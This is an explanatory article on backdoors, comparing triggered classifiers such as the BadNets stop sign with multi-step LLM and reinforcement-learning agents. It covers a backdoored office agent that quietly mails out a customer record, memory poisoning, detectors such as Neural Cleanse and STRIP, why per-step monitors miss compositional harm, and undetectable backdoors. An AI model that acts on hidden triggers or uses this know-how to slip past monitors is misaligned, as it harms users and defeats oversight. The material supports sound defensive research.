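# Backdoors in multi-step AI agents compared with backdoors in classifiers

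## What a backdoor is in a classifier and in an agent

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular condition, called the trigger, appears. Without the trigger, the system works as its users expect, so ordinary testing reveals nothing wrong. The payload is what the system does once triggered. The problem grew out of how people obtain models. Training is expensive, so many users download a finished model, pay someone else to train one, or fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Each route gives a stranger the chance to add a behaviour the user never asked for.

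Early work on backdoors dealt with image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. Much of the newer work deals with agents, systems that repeatedly observe, choose an action and see the result. A typical agent in 2026 is a language model inside a harness, the software that feeds it text, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. It can read mail, query a database or run code, and a trigger can set off a chain of actions that each look harmless. This makes detection harder, because many monitors judge one message or one action at a time.

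### One input, one label

A classifier is a function that maps an input x to a label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave a definition of the backdoored version that still serves. Let P(x) equal 1 if the input carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. A backdoored classifier then meets two conditions:

- where P(x) = 0, it labels inputs about as accurately as an honestly trained classifier, well enough to pass the user's own tests;
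- where P(x) = 1, it returns a label of the attacker's choosing, different from the one an honest classifier would return.

A carmaker might buy a road-sign classifier and test it on thousands of photographs. If none of them shows a stop sign with one particular sticker on it, the classifier can achieve the promised accuracy and still label such signs "speed limit". When the car's camera picks up a stop sign with that sticker on the road, the car may drive through the junction.

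The whole attack is contained in one picture and its label, so anyone who has both can see the mistake without knowing what came before. The classifier also carries nothing over from one picture to the next. If the next sign has no sticker, the classifier labels it correctly.

### A policy in a loop

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule usually implemented as a neural network. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for language models as a loop. At step i, the agent has the user's request and a history of everything it has thought, done and observed so far. The policy samples the next thought and action based on the request and this history. The environment then returns a new observation, which is added to the history for step i + 1. The trajectory is the ordered record of every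 observation, thought and action in one run.

For agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoored policy with two approximate equalities. Write π(· | x) for the probabilities that a policy π gives to each possible action when it sees x, and x* for the same x with the trigger added:

- π_backdoored(· | x) ≈ π_clean(· | x)
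- π_backdoored(· | x*) ≈ π_target(· | x*)

The target policy is whatever the attacker wants the agent to do. The definition has the same form as the one for classifiers, with probabilities over actions in place of labels. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) gives the attacker two practical goals. Without the trigger, the poisoned policy should perform about as well as an unpoisoned one from the same training method. In a triggered state, it should take the attacker's action however bad the consequences. For an agent that keeps a record of its run, x has to stand for the whole history. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) makes this explicit with a trigger that may depend on past states, so the present state alone no longer determines how the agent behaves.

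The equations leave out the feedback loop between the agent and its environment. A triggered action changes what the agent observes next, and the policy then responds to that observation. Yang and colleagues note that the observations after the backdoor activates may differ from those of a normal run even though the attacker did not modify them.

Consider an office agent with access to a customer database and a mail account. An employee asks it for a summary of overdue invoices.

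1. The agent queries the accounts system. One of the customers on the list has the name that serves as the trigger.
2. It opens that customer's full record.
3. It goes through the remaining invoices and drafts the summary.
4. It sends a message to an outside address, with details from the record in the body.
5. It hands the employee a correct summary.

Office agents routinely look up customers and send mail. To leak a record, the agent must bring it into its history at step 2 and send it out at step 4, with legitimate work in between. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a similar experiment. When certain topics came up, its backdoored agents queried their stored memory of the user and then put what they found in an outgoing web request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the trigger worked more than 94%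 of the time across three model families. The experiment used invented user profiles and ran the tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach.

Three things have changed since the road sign: when the trigger can arrive, what the payload consists of, and what makes an action harmful.

The employee's request contained nothing unusual. The trigger came from the accounts system after the run had begun, so a filter on user requests would never have received it. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the example of a trigger that is the presence of a certain file in a directory. Yu and colleagues distinguish instant triggers, such as a patch of pixels in one frame, from sequential triggers, such as a pattern of moves over several consecutive steps, where no single frame contains the trigger.

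Someone has to put the sticker on the stop sign to trigger that backdoor, but Yang and colleagues argue that an agent's trigger can be an everyday phrase or goal, so that ordinary users activate the backdoor without knowing it. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead holds that a trigger must be rare in normal operation or users will grow suspicious. Each is probably right about a different kind of attacker. A common trigger reaches more victims but also gives them more chances to notice, which suggests that it suits quiet payloads, such as steering purchases towards one brand, better than destructive ones.

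A backdoored classifier's payload is a single wrong label, while an agent's can be a sequence of actions. These actions can happen in the middle of a run and leave the final answer correct, as in the office example, so checking the answer doesn't reveal them. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoored coding agents, the payload consists of structured tool calls, which the harness executes without anyone having to read the output and act on it.

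A backdoor that must produce a sequence of actions also has more chances to fail than one that must produce a single label. If a payload needs five steps and the agent performs each with probability 0.95, given that it performed the earlier ones, the full payload succeeds about 77% of the time. For the same agent, an experimenter who counts the first malicious call as a success will report a higher success rate than one who counts only completed payloads.

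**Harm that depends on context.** Sending a customer's record to a stranger is a breach, but the tool call may look almost identical to one that sends the record to the customer. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that harm in agents can arise from a combination of authorised actions, none of which is harmful alone. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, define this property as "local benignness". An attack is locally benign for a given monitor if every piece looks harmless in that monitor's view but the assembled whole is malicious. The same attack may therefore be locally benign for a monitor that reads single messages and obvious to one that reads the full trajectory.

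### Where a backdoor can live

A classifier's backdoor is usually in its weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Attackers most often plant it through the training data, adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want so that the model learns the association. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists two other methods, editing the weights directly and tampering with the architecture, for instance by replacing a standard component with a malicious version. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which 250 documents, 0.00016% of the largest training run, were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made language models produce gibberish. The experiment does not show whether so few documents could plant a multi-step leak.

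A backdoor can be hidden in more parts of an agent than of a classifier. Matsuoka treats a backdoor as a conditional policy of the whole system, where the condition can depend on the weights, the current input, the memory, the tools or the harness settings. The table condenses Matsuoka's list and adds one-off prompt injection for comparison.

| Where the rule sits | How it gets there | What removes it |
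|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Poisoned training data, tampered fine-tuning, direct edits | Replacing the model with a known-good checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) |
| Memory or document store | A planted record, document or "successful" past task | Rebuilding the store from records of known origin |
| Harness and tools | A malicious startup prompt, tool description or plugin | Restoring the configuration and reinstalling the tools |
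| Current input only (prompt injection) | An email, web page or tool result with instructions in it | Clearing the context |

Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted text, mixed in with the agent's legitimate instructions, gets the agent to follow it. An email that tells the agent to forward the customer file is an injection. The malicious instruction is in the text, arrives at run time, and can work on a clean model. A backdoor's trigger doesn't have to contain an instruction. In the office example, the trigger is only a name, which would have no effect on a clean agent because only the backdoored agent already has a rule for responding to it.

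The distinction between an injection and a backdoor blurs when the agent saves the injected text. If an email persuades the agent to write a rule into its long-term memory, and a later message activates that rule, the injection has become something that behaves like a backdoor. Matsuoka therefore classifies implants by durability, calling an implant durable if it remains after the current context is cleared. Logs may not help an investigator tell these attacks apart, because a backdoor in the weights, a planted memory and a one-off injection can all leave the same trail of tool calls.

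Researchers disagree about whether content planted in an agent's memory counts as a backdoor. NIST defines a backdoor attack as a kind of poisoning, which happens while a model is in training, so its definition excludes attacks on an agent's memory or tools. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition and groups backdoors by whether they compromise an agent's planning, memory or tools. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, includes backdoors in plugins, tools and chat templates as well as in weights, but it classifies AgentPoison, a well-known attack that plants content in an agent's memory, as memory poisoning. *BackdoorAgent* classifies the same attack as a backdoor.

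The number of attacks counted as backdoors depends on how broadly the term is used. Of the 284 distinct attacks in the review, Truong-Le and colleagues class 19 as backdoors and 34 as poisoning of memory or retrieved documents. Yet 31 of those 34 activate when the agent later retrieves the planted content, which is effectively a trigger. The broad usage seems reasonable if writers always state where the backdoor is stored, because the location determines which detectors could find it, and a scan of the weights, for example, cannot find a rule stored in a database.

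### Measuring attacks and detectors

The basic measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of triggered runs in which the planted behaviour occurs. On its own, this rate is a poor measure of stealth, so careful experimenters also report how well the agent does its intended job. In one test by Feng and colleagues, a coding agent running on GPT-5 mini with planted memory content showed the attacker's behaviour in 78% of triggered runs. It still completed 75% of its tasks in those runs, compared with 82% for the clean agent.

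Defenders can use a per-output detector, which judges one input, output or step without the rest of the trajectory, or a trajectory-level detector, which judges several steps together, during or after the run. A guard model, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text or actions, can be either kind, depending on how much of the run it is given.

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still perform poorly at any threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate. One of Hu and Wang's monitors had an AUROC of 0.874 but caught only a quarter of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

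The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags. For a classifier, the item is one input. For an agent it may be a step or a whole run, and the two rates can be far apart. Suppose a per-output detector flags each harmless step with probability a, and any flag halts the run. A harmless step passes with probability 1 − a. If the steps are independent, all T of them pass with probability (1 − a)^T, so the detector halts a harmless run with probability

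1 − (1 − a)^T.

If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step (a = 1%), and these errors are independent, it would interrupt 13% of harmless 14-step runs and 39% of harmless 50-step runs.

Independence is a strong assumption. Hu and Wang show that without it, the run-level rate can be as high as T × a, or 50% for the longer runs. The rate could also in principle drop to 1%, if all the flags fall in the same few unusual runs. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested detectors on agents that either leaked information or refused to, and found that flags do cluster within runs. It concludes that an operator cannot work out from the per-call rate how many runs a detector would halt, which is why that number has to be measured on whole runs.

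The same arithmetic applies to backdoored runs, which can make a weak detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector cannot distinguish any step of a 50-step backdoored run from ordinary office work. It will still raise an alarm 39% of the time, as often as on a harmless run, so the alarm is no evidence of a backdoor. Hu and Wang prove more generally that when single steps carry no evidence, a rule that raises an alarm on any flagged step can catch more backdoored runs only by raising more false alarms.

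One remedy is to define the error over the whole run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts an alarm at any step of a safe sequence as a false alarm for the sequence. *E-valuator* (2025) sets its threshold from the highest score that each harmless run reaches. This approach makes detectors less sensitive. If steps are independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of 50-step runs requires a step-level rate of about 0.1%. With a threshold set to halt at most one harmless run in twenty, the detector in *Pre-Crime for Agents* caught only 26% of the leaking runs by their first leak.

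The share of alarms that are false is another quantity, though it often goes by a similar name. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors fell on safe trajectories. The share can be this high even when a monitor flags few of the safe runs. If 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, and a detector catches 90 of them and flags 1% of the rest, it raises 189 alarms, of which 99, or 52%, are false. This share rises as bad runs become rarer, and runs in which a backdoor fires are likely to be very rare.

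## An image classifier with a trigger, and the detectors built for it

The stop sign with a sticker comes from an experiment that Gu and colleagues ran in 2017. Within two years, other researchers had built the detectors that later work still uses as baselines. Each one depends on an assumption about how a backdoored classifier behaves, and most of these assumptions fail for agents.

### The BadNets experiment

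Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network labelled 99.5% of the test digits correctly. They then copied some of the training images, brightened one or a few pixels in a corner, changed the labels on the copies and retrained the same network on the enlarged set. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the false label to at most 0.09% of the digits with the brightened pixels.

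In another version, the trigger was meant to make the network label each digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. To do this, the network still had to recognise the digit correctly. It failed to give the shifted label on only 0.56% of triggered images, and on clean images it did slightly better than a network trained without the backdoor.

The road-sign classifier was trained on 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the network labelled 90% to 94% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. A buyer who checked each group separately might have noticed a problem, because in the bomb version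 accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

Retraining did not remove the backdoor. The team kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of triggered ones correctly, while a network that had never been backdoored scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger no longer produced one chosen label, but it still reduced accuracy. This happened because retraining left the last feature layer unchanged. Three groups of neurons in that layer fired only when the sticker was present, and they still fired in the Swedish network.

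### Neural Cleanse: searching for the smallest patch

A buyer who has a network and some clean images can try to reconstruct a trigger without ever having seen it. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, treats the trigger as a shortcut to a particular label. Making a network give every image the same wrong label normally takes a large change to the images, but a small patch is enough if a backdoor leads to that label.

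1. Choose a label t and search for a patch that makes the network answer t for every clean image. The patch has a mask m, which sets how strongly it covers each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and a colour pattern Δ. The patched image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. The search minimises loss(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|, where f is the network, the loss is low when the network answers t, and |m| is the total size of the mask. The program adjusts the weight λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.
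2. Repeat the search for every label, which gives one small patch per label.
3. Look for a patch that is abnormally small. Let M be the median patch size and D the median distance of the sizes from M. The outlier index of a patch is |size − M| / (1.4826 × D). If the index exceeds 2 and the patch is smaller than the median, the label counts as infected.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks with between 10 and 2,622 labels. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method was less precise about which label was infected. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 uninfected labels along with the real target. In two other networks, the patch it found was in a different place from the attacker's trigger and between six and eleven times smaller. Even so, after the team retrained each network to ignore the recovered patch,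 the original trigger worked at most 6.7% of the time.

The method works only if the trigger is small compared with the patches for clean labels. On a set of German road signs, triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, no longer stood out. Most labels must also be clean. When more than eight of the 43 road-sign labels had their own triggers, small patches were no longer unusual. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that the method also misses triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image, because it looks for a fixed pattern of pixels.

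A trigger that works only on certain classes of image causes a different problem, because no single patch forces the target label on every image. The defender can instead search each pair of source and target labels. This worked in a small test on digits, but it takes much longer. For the face-recognition network, searching by target label alone took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. Searching every pair at that speed would take about nine months. The Neural Cleanse paper proposes a faster search by elimination but leaves its evaluation to future work.

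### STRIP: blending the input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it arrives instead of examining the network in advance. The defender needs some clean images and the network's probability for each label, but not its weights.

1. Make N copies of the incoming image and blend each one with a different clean image.
2. Run the network on every blend and calculate the entropy of its answer, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of label i. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely.
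3. Average the N entropies and flag the image if the result is below a threshold.

A clean network becomes less confident when a 3 is laid over an 8. If the 8 carries a trigger whose target is 7, a backdoored network classifies the blend as 7 with near certainty, whatever image is laid over the 8. The formula measures the network's confidence on each blend, not whether the blends get the same label. When the trigger has one fixed target label, the triggered blends get both high confidence and the same label.

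The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, for example at the level that flags 1% of them. At that setting, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered images in its tests on German road signs and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its highest miss rate was 1.85%, on digits with a small square as the trigger. It also caught a trigger that covered the entire image, which Neural Cleanse would probably miss, and it worked against ten triggers for ten different labels. For road signs, ten blends were enough, and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 needed for classification.

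Like Neural Cleanse, STRIP has trouble with backdoors whose effect depends on the image's original class. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Triggered images still had different entropies from clean ones, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to set the entropy threshold, and in practice has none. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers. Neither detector was designed to catch the BadNets backdoor that moved each digit up by one, although it was part of the experiment that started the field. It causes STRIP the same difficulty because blending in another digit can change which wrong answer the network gives.

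### Finding poisoned examples in the training data

A user who trains a network on data from strangers has the poisoned examples on disk and can search for them. Suppose one is a stop sign with a sticker, labeled "speed limit". The network picks up the features of a stop sign and a sticker in that image, but different features in a real speed-limit sign, even though both have the same label. This difference should be visible in the network's activations, the values its neurons take while it processes an image.

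Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, train a network on the suspect data and record its last hidden layer's activations for every training example. They reduce these activations to ten dimensions and split the examples under each label into two clusters. The algorithm produces two clusters even from clean data, so a further test is needed to decide whether one is poisoned. Their most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the excluded examples. If it classifies most of the examples labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, those examples are probably poisoned.

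With 10% of the digits under each label poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. The same procedure on the raw pixels was 58.6% accurate, so nearly all of the separation came from what the network had learned.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of data but give each example a score. For the examples under one label, let R(xᵢ) be the activations for example i and R̄ their average. The method finds the direction v along which the activations vary most, and scores each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

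τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The user estimates the largest possible number of poisoned examples, then removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring examples from every label, because the target label is unknown. The user then retrains the network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues also prove that the scores separate the two groups if the squared distance between the group averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. The gap that guarantees separation grows as the poisoned share shrinks, from about 8σ when 10% of a label's examples are poisoned to about 11σ when 5% are.

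They tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 under one label. With 500, the removal step missed at most seven on their main network. In the hardest case, it missed 57 of 250, but after retraining, the trigger worked on only 2.0% of images, down from 74.2%. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures work less well against subtler attacks. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), activation clustering is poor at separating poisoned images from clean ones when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. In most of the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned images, even when the target label was known. Spectral signatures are still used, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature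 in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts them to models that process program code. Neither method helps a buyer who receives only a finished network, because both need the poisoned data, which the attacker has no reason to hand over.

### From ten labels to ten trillion sequences

| Detector | What the defender needs | What it assumes | Where an agent differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The network and clean images | A small patch, one target label and few labels to search | The payload can be any of a huge number of action sequences |
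| STRIP | The network's probabilities and clean images | One decision per input and a fixed target label | The triggered action can change from step to step |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The training data and the network's activations | Poisoned examples that the network represents differently | The user often has only the finished model |

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, so a classifier with ten labels takes about two and a half minutes at 14.6 seconds per search. An agent that calls one of 20 tools at each of 10 steps has 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible sequences of tool calls, not counting differences in what it writes in each call. Running one search per sequence at the same speed would take 4.7 million years.

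A defender could search for single tool calls instead, which would need only 20 searches, but the attacker's trigger would not stand out in the outlier test. In a classifier, a small patch that forces one label on every image is abnormal. An agent is supposed to follow short instructions, so "email this to Dana" makes even a clean agent call its mail tool, and every other tool also has some short text that leads to it. The harm may also come from the combination of calls, as in the office agent's leak.

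In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents by editing fewer than ten neurons. They note that methods that search for a fixed target class make assumptions that don't fit an agent whose trigger depends on context and that generates its action word by word. Their attack also uses no poisoned training data, so clustering would have no poisoned examples to find.

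STRIP does not search over targets, but it still needs a stable output. *TMT* (2026), a study of robots, argues that a triggered robot does not have to produce the same output at every moment. In that study, an adapted STRIP detected few triggers on unfamiliar tasks. False alarms would also accumulate over a long run if the check ran at every step, and an attack split across several agents may have no single step that looks suspicious.

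A check on internal activations avoids the problem of scale because it doesn't require guessing the payload. If a network behaves differently when a trigger is present, its activations must also differ somewhere, since identical activations in any layer would lead to identical outputs. A defender can record activations during harmless runs and look for departures from them. A ten-step run needs ten checks, however many sequences the agent could have produced. BadNets provides an early example of such a difference in activations, in neurons that fired for the sticker and continued to do so after the labels had changed.

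This is a reason to try such checks on agents, but it doesn't guarantee that they work. A new and legitimate task also changes the activations, and the triggered and harmless cases still partly overlap in *TMT*'s plots. Detection was easier with activation clustering because it could compare hundreds of poisoned examples at once, while a monitor may have only the current run.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

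Detection has limits even for classifiers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant certain backdoors that no efficient algorithm can find, provided that some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

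The paper defines an undetectable backdoor by comparing two classifiers, each with two labels. An honest trainer returns a classifier h, while an attacker returns a backdoored classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input x to produce an input x′ to which h̃ gives the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the algorithm may examine, and the paper has a separate theorem for each of two kinds of access.

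For every training procedure, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is undetectable to anyone who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor checks inputs for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature changes the classifier's answer, and nobody without the key can efficiently find an input that has one, even with access to the weights. However, the construction does not hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so someone who inspects the network may notice it.

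The guarantee that covers full access to the weights and training data is much stronger, but its theorem applies only to a narrow class of classifiers. The trainer draws the weights of their single hidden layer at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output layer. For the main version, the proof depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. The attacker trains honestly on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, so even a client who verified every step of the training would also have to verify where those numbers came from.

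Spectral signatures fail against this second kind of backdoor because a spectral test that could find it would also solve the lattice problem. The test can still be useful against ordinary poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues say that spectral defences suggest backdoors planted through training data are likely to be detectable.

Their summary, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, is broader than the second theorem, which doesn't cover the deep image classifiers in the BadNets experiment. Both theorems also concern a defender who examines the model without having seen a triggered input, so they don't rule out detecting the trigger when someone uses it. In the construction with random features, the attacker adds the same small change to every input, so one triggered example is enough to reveal that change.

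Later work has been closing the gap. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extension to a wider class of networks and to language models under full access, but it relies on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. The paper also studies a stronger property for deep networks, which would defeat even a detector with unlimited computing time. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) addresses already trained classifiers with many layers, the kind that people download.

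Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider how to disable a backdoor without finding it. They show that further training is unreliable by proving that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. Another option is to classify many noisy copies of each input and average the answers, which prevents a small change to the input from flipping the result if the noise is larger than that change. But too much noise makes the classifier inaccurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change.

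## Game-playing agents trained to fail on a signal

Some of the earliest backdoored agents played Atari games and simulated sports. They learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its policy to collect more. Developers now also use the method to train language models. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less:

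G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds 0.35 to the return, and at γ = 0.99 it adds 0.90. A backdoor usually makes the agent do something that ruins its later rewards, so the attacker has to overcome the training objective.

### One forced action or a different strategy

*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides backdoors in these agents into two types. An action-level backdoor ties each trigger to one action. For example, a car might turn sharply when the trigger appears and drive normally once it is gone. A policy-level backdoor ties the trigger to a whole strategy, such as driving to a hospital instead of a school, by whatever route.

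With an action-level backdoor, an attacker can choose when to attack, or steer the agent towards a new goal by showing one trigger after another. But the trigger has to be present whenever the attacker wants the action. A policy-level backdoor may need only one brief signal, but the attacker has to choose the strategy during training.

In an action-level attack, the trigger and the bad action occur in the same step, so a detector that checks each output separately can examine both together, as it could with the stop sign and its sticker. In a policy-level attack, the signal may have disappeared long before the agent starts to fail.

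### BackdooRL: losing to an opponent who pauses

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) presents a policy-level backdoor that an attacker can activate without tampering with the victim's input. In a two-player game, each player observes the other, so the attacker can play as the opponent and give the signal through its own movements.

The team used four simulated contests between jointed bodies. Two were versions of Run to Goal, a race to opposite finish lines, with four-legged "ants" in one and humanoids in the other. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, a player wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing when the opponent falls. The main signal was the opponent standing still for a short time.

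Suppose the opponent stands still for ten steps and then starts to run. The positions and speeds that the victim observes at step 11 could also occur in an ordinary match. A policy that depends only on the current observation must treat the two cases alike, so the victim would go back to playing properly as soon as the signal ended. To keep failing, it has to remember the signal. Wang and colleagues therefore used an LSTM, a neural network with an internal state h that it updates at every step from the previous state and the new observation:

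h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

The network chooses its action from h_t, which can differ between two matches even when x_t is the same. The team estimates that this memory lasts at most hundreds of steps, so the victim has to lose within that time. Standing still would be a slow way to lose because a motionless body can block the opponent's path, so the team trained a strategy that lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps. In the humanoid race, it lost in 54 steps on average instead of 110. The team then trained the victim to imitate a mixture of matches, some with normal play and some in which the signal led to failure.

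| Game | Clean agent wins | Backdoored agent wins, no signal | Backdoored agent wins, after signal | Ties after signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 2.4% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 69.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

The signal cut the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The opponent's skill is unlikely to explain the drop, because an opponent that stands still loses time. The backdoor was better at preventing wins than at causing losses. In the humanoid race, the victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8% because most of the triggered matches ended in a tie.

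A longer pause made the victim lose more often but was easier to notice. In the ant race, the victim won 40.9% of matches after a five-step pause and 5.0% after a 100-step pause.

In three of the games, a buyer who measured the win rate in ordinary matches would have found nothing wrong. In Sumo, the backdoored agent's win rate was seven percentage points lower than a clean agent's, even without the signal. A thousand matches would be enough to detect that gap, but only if the buyer had a clean agent for comparison.

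Further training on 1,000 normal matches did not remove the backdoor. The win rate after the signal rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three games and fell by 5 in the humanoid race. Another 500 passes through the data changed these rates by at most about one point. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on normal matches strengthens the winning strategy without erasing the failing one, because those matches seldom contain the signal.

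### TrojDRL: one patch, one action

Two years earlier, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted action-level backdoors in agents that played six Atari games. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in a corner of the screen. They added it to as few as 20,000 of the 80 million training frames (0.025%) and changed the reward on those frames to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other.

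With the patch on screen, the agents took the target action at least 99% of the time. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 24 patched frames, roughly the time between two hits of the ball. A clean agent shown the same patch lasted 723 frames. Without the patch, the backdoored agent lasted 660 frames and the clean one 613, a small difference given how much the results varied from run to run. An "untargeted" version, which acted at random when the patch appeared, failed just as quickly.

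This attack is similar to the BadNets experiment, so some detectors built for classifiers should work on it too. When Kiourti and colleagues ran one of them, Neural Cleanse, on the Breakout agent with a single target action, it recovered a patch close to the real one. It failed on the untargeted agent, which has no single action to search for.

Activation clustering failed on the targeted agent too. At 0.025%, the poisoned frames were too few to form a cluster. When the team raised their share to 10%, they still merged with clean frames. The method assumes that a network chooses each label for one reason on clean inputs, but the agent seemed to choose the target action for two reasons in ordinary play, and the two clusters corresponded to those reasons. With three clusters the poisoned frames separated, but a defender who didn't already know which frames were poisoned would have had no reason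 to choose three.

Retraining is also a problem for spectral signatures, because game frames have no correct labels to train on, and collecting new data from the environment could introduce more poisoned samples.

More recently, Yu and colleagues adapted STRIP to agents. Their version raised the score of a triggered Breakout agent from 33 to 445, the level of normal play. With their version of Neural Cleanse, the agent scored 23. They report no STRIP result for the BackdooRL games.

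### Why a fixed bonus may not teach a costly action

TrojDRL gives the agent a fixed bonus for taking the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays in a game, and the attacker wants it to take an action that ends the game. On frames with the trigger, the attacker gives a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other.

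- If the agent obeys, the game ends and its return is 1.
- If it refuses, its return is −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to −1 + 9 = 8.

The agent learns to ignore the trigger. In this game, the attacker could fix this by raising the bonus c above 4.5, since c is then larger than 9 − c. In other games no bonus is large enough. For example, if the target action is fatal only at this step and the trigger stays on screen afterwards, an agent that refuses once can obey safely at every later step and collect the bonus each time. Its return is −c + 9c = 8c, compared with c for obeying now, so refusing returns eight times as much however large the bonus is.

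*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves the general point with two small environments. In the first, the target action returns only c, while an alternative returns more than 2c whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5. In the second, the bonus can spoil ordinary play. The agent learns to take a slow route instead of a fast one because a longer trip offers more chances to collect the bonus, and a buyer might notice this.

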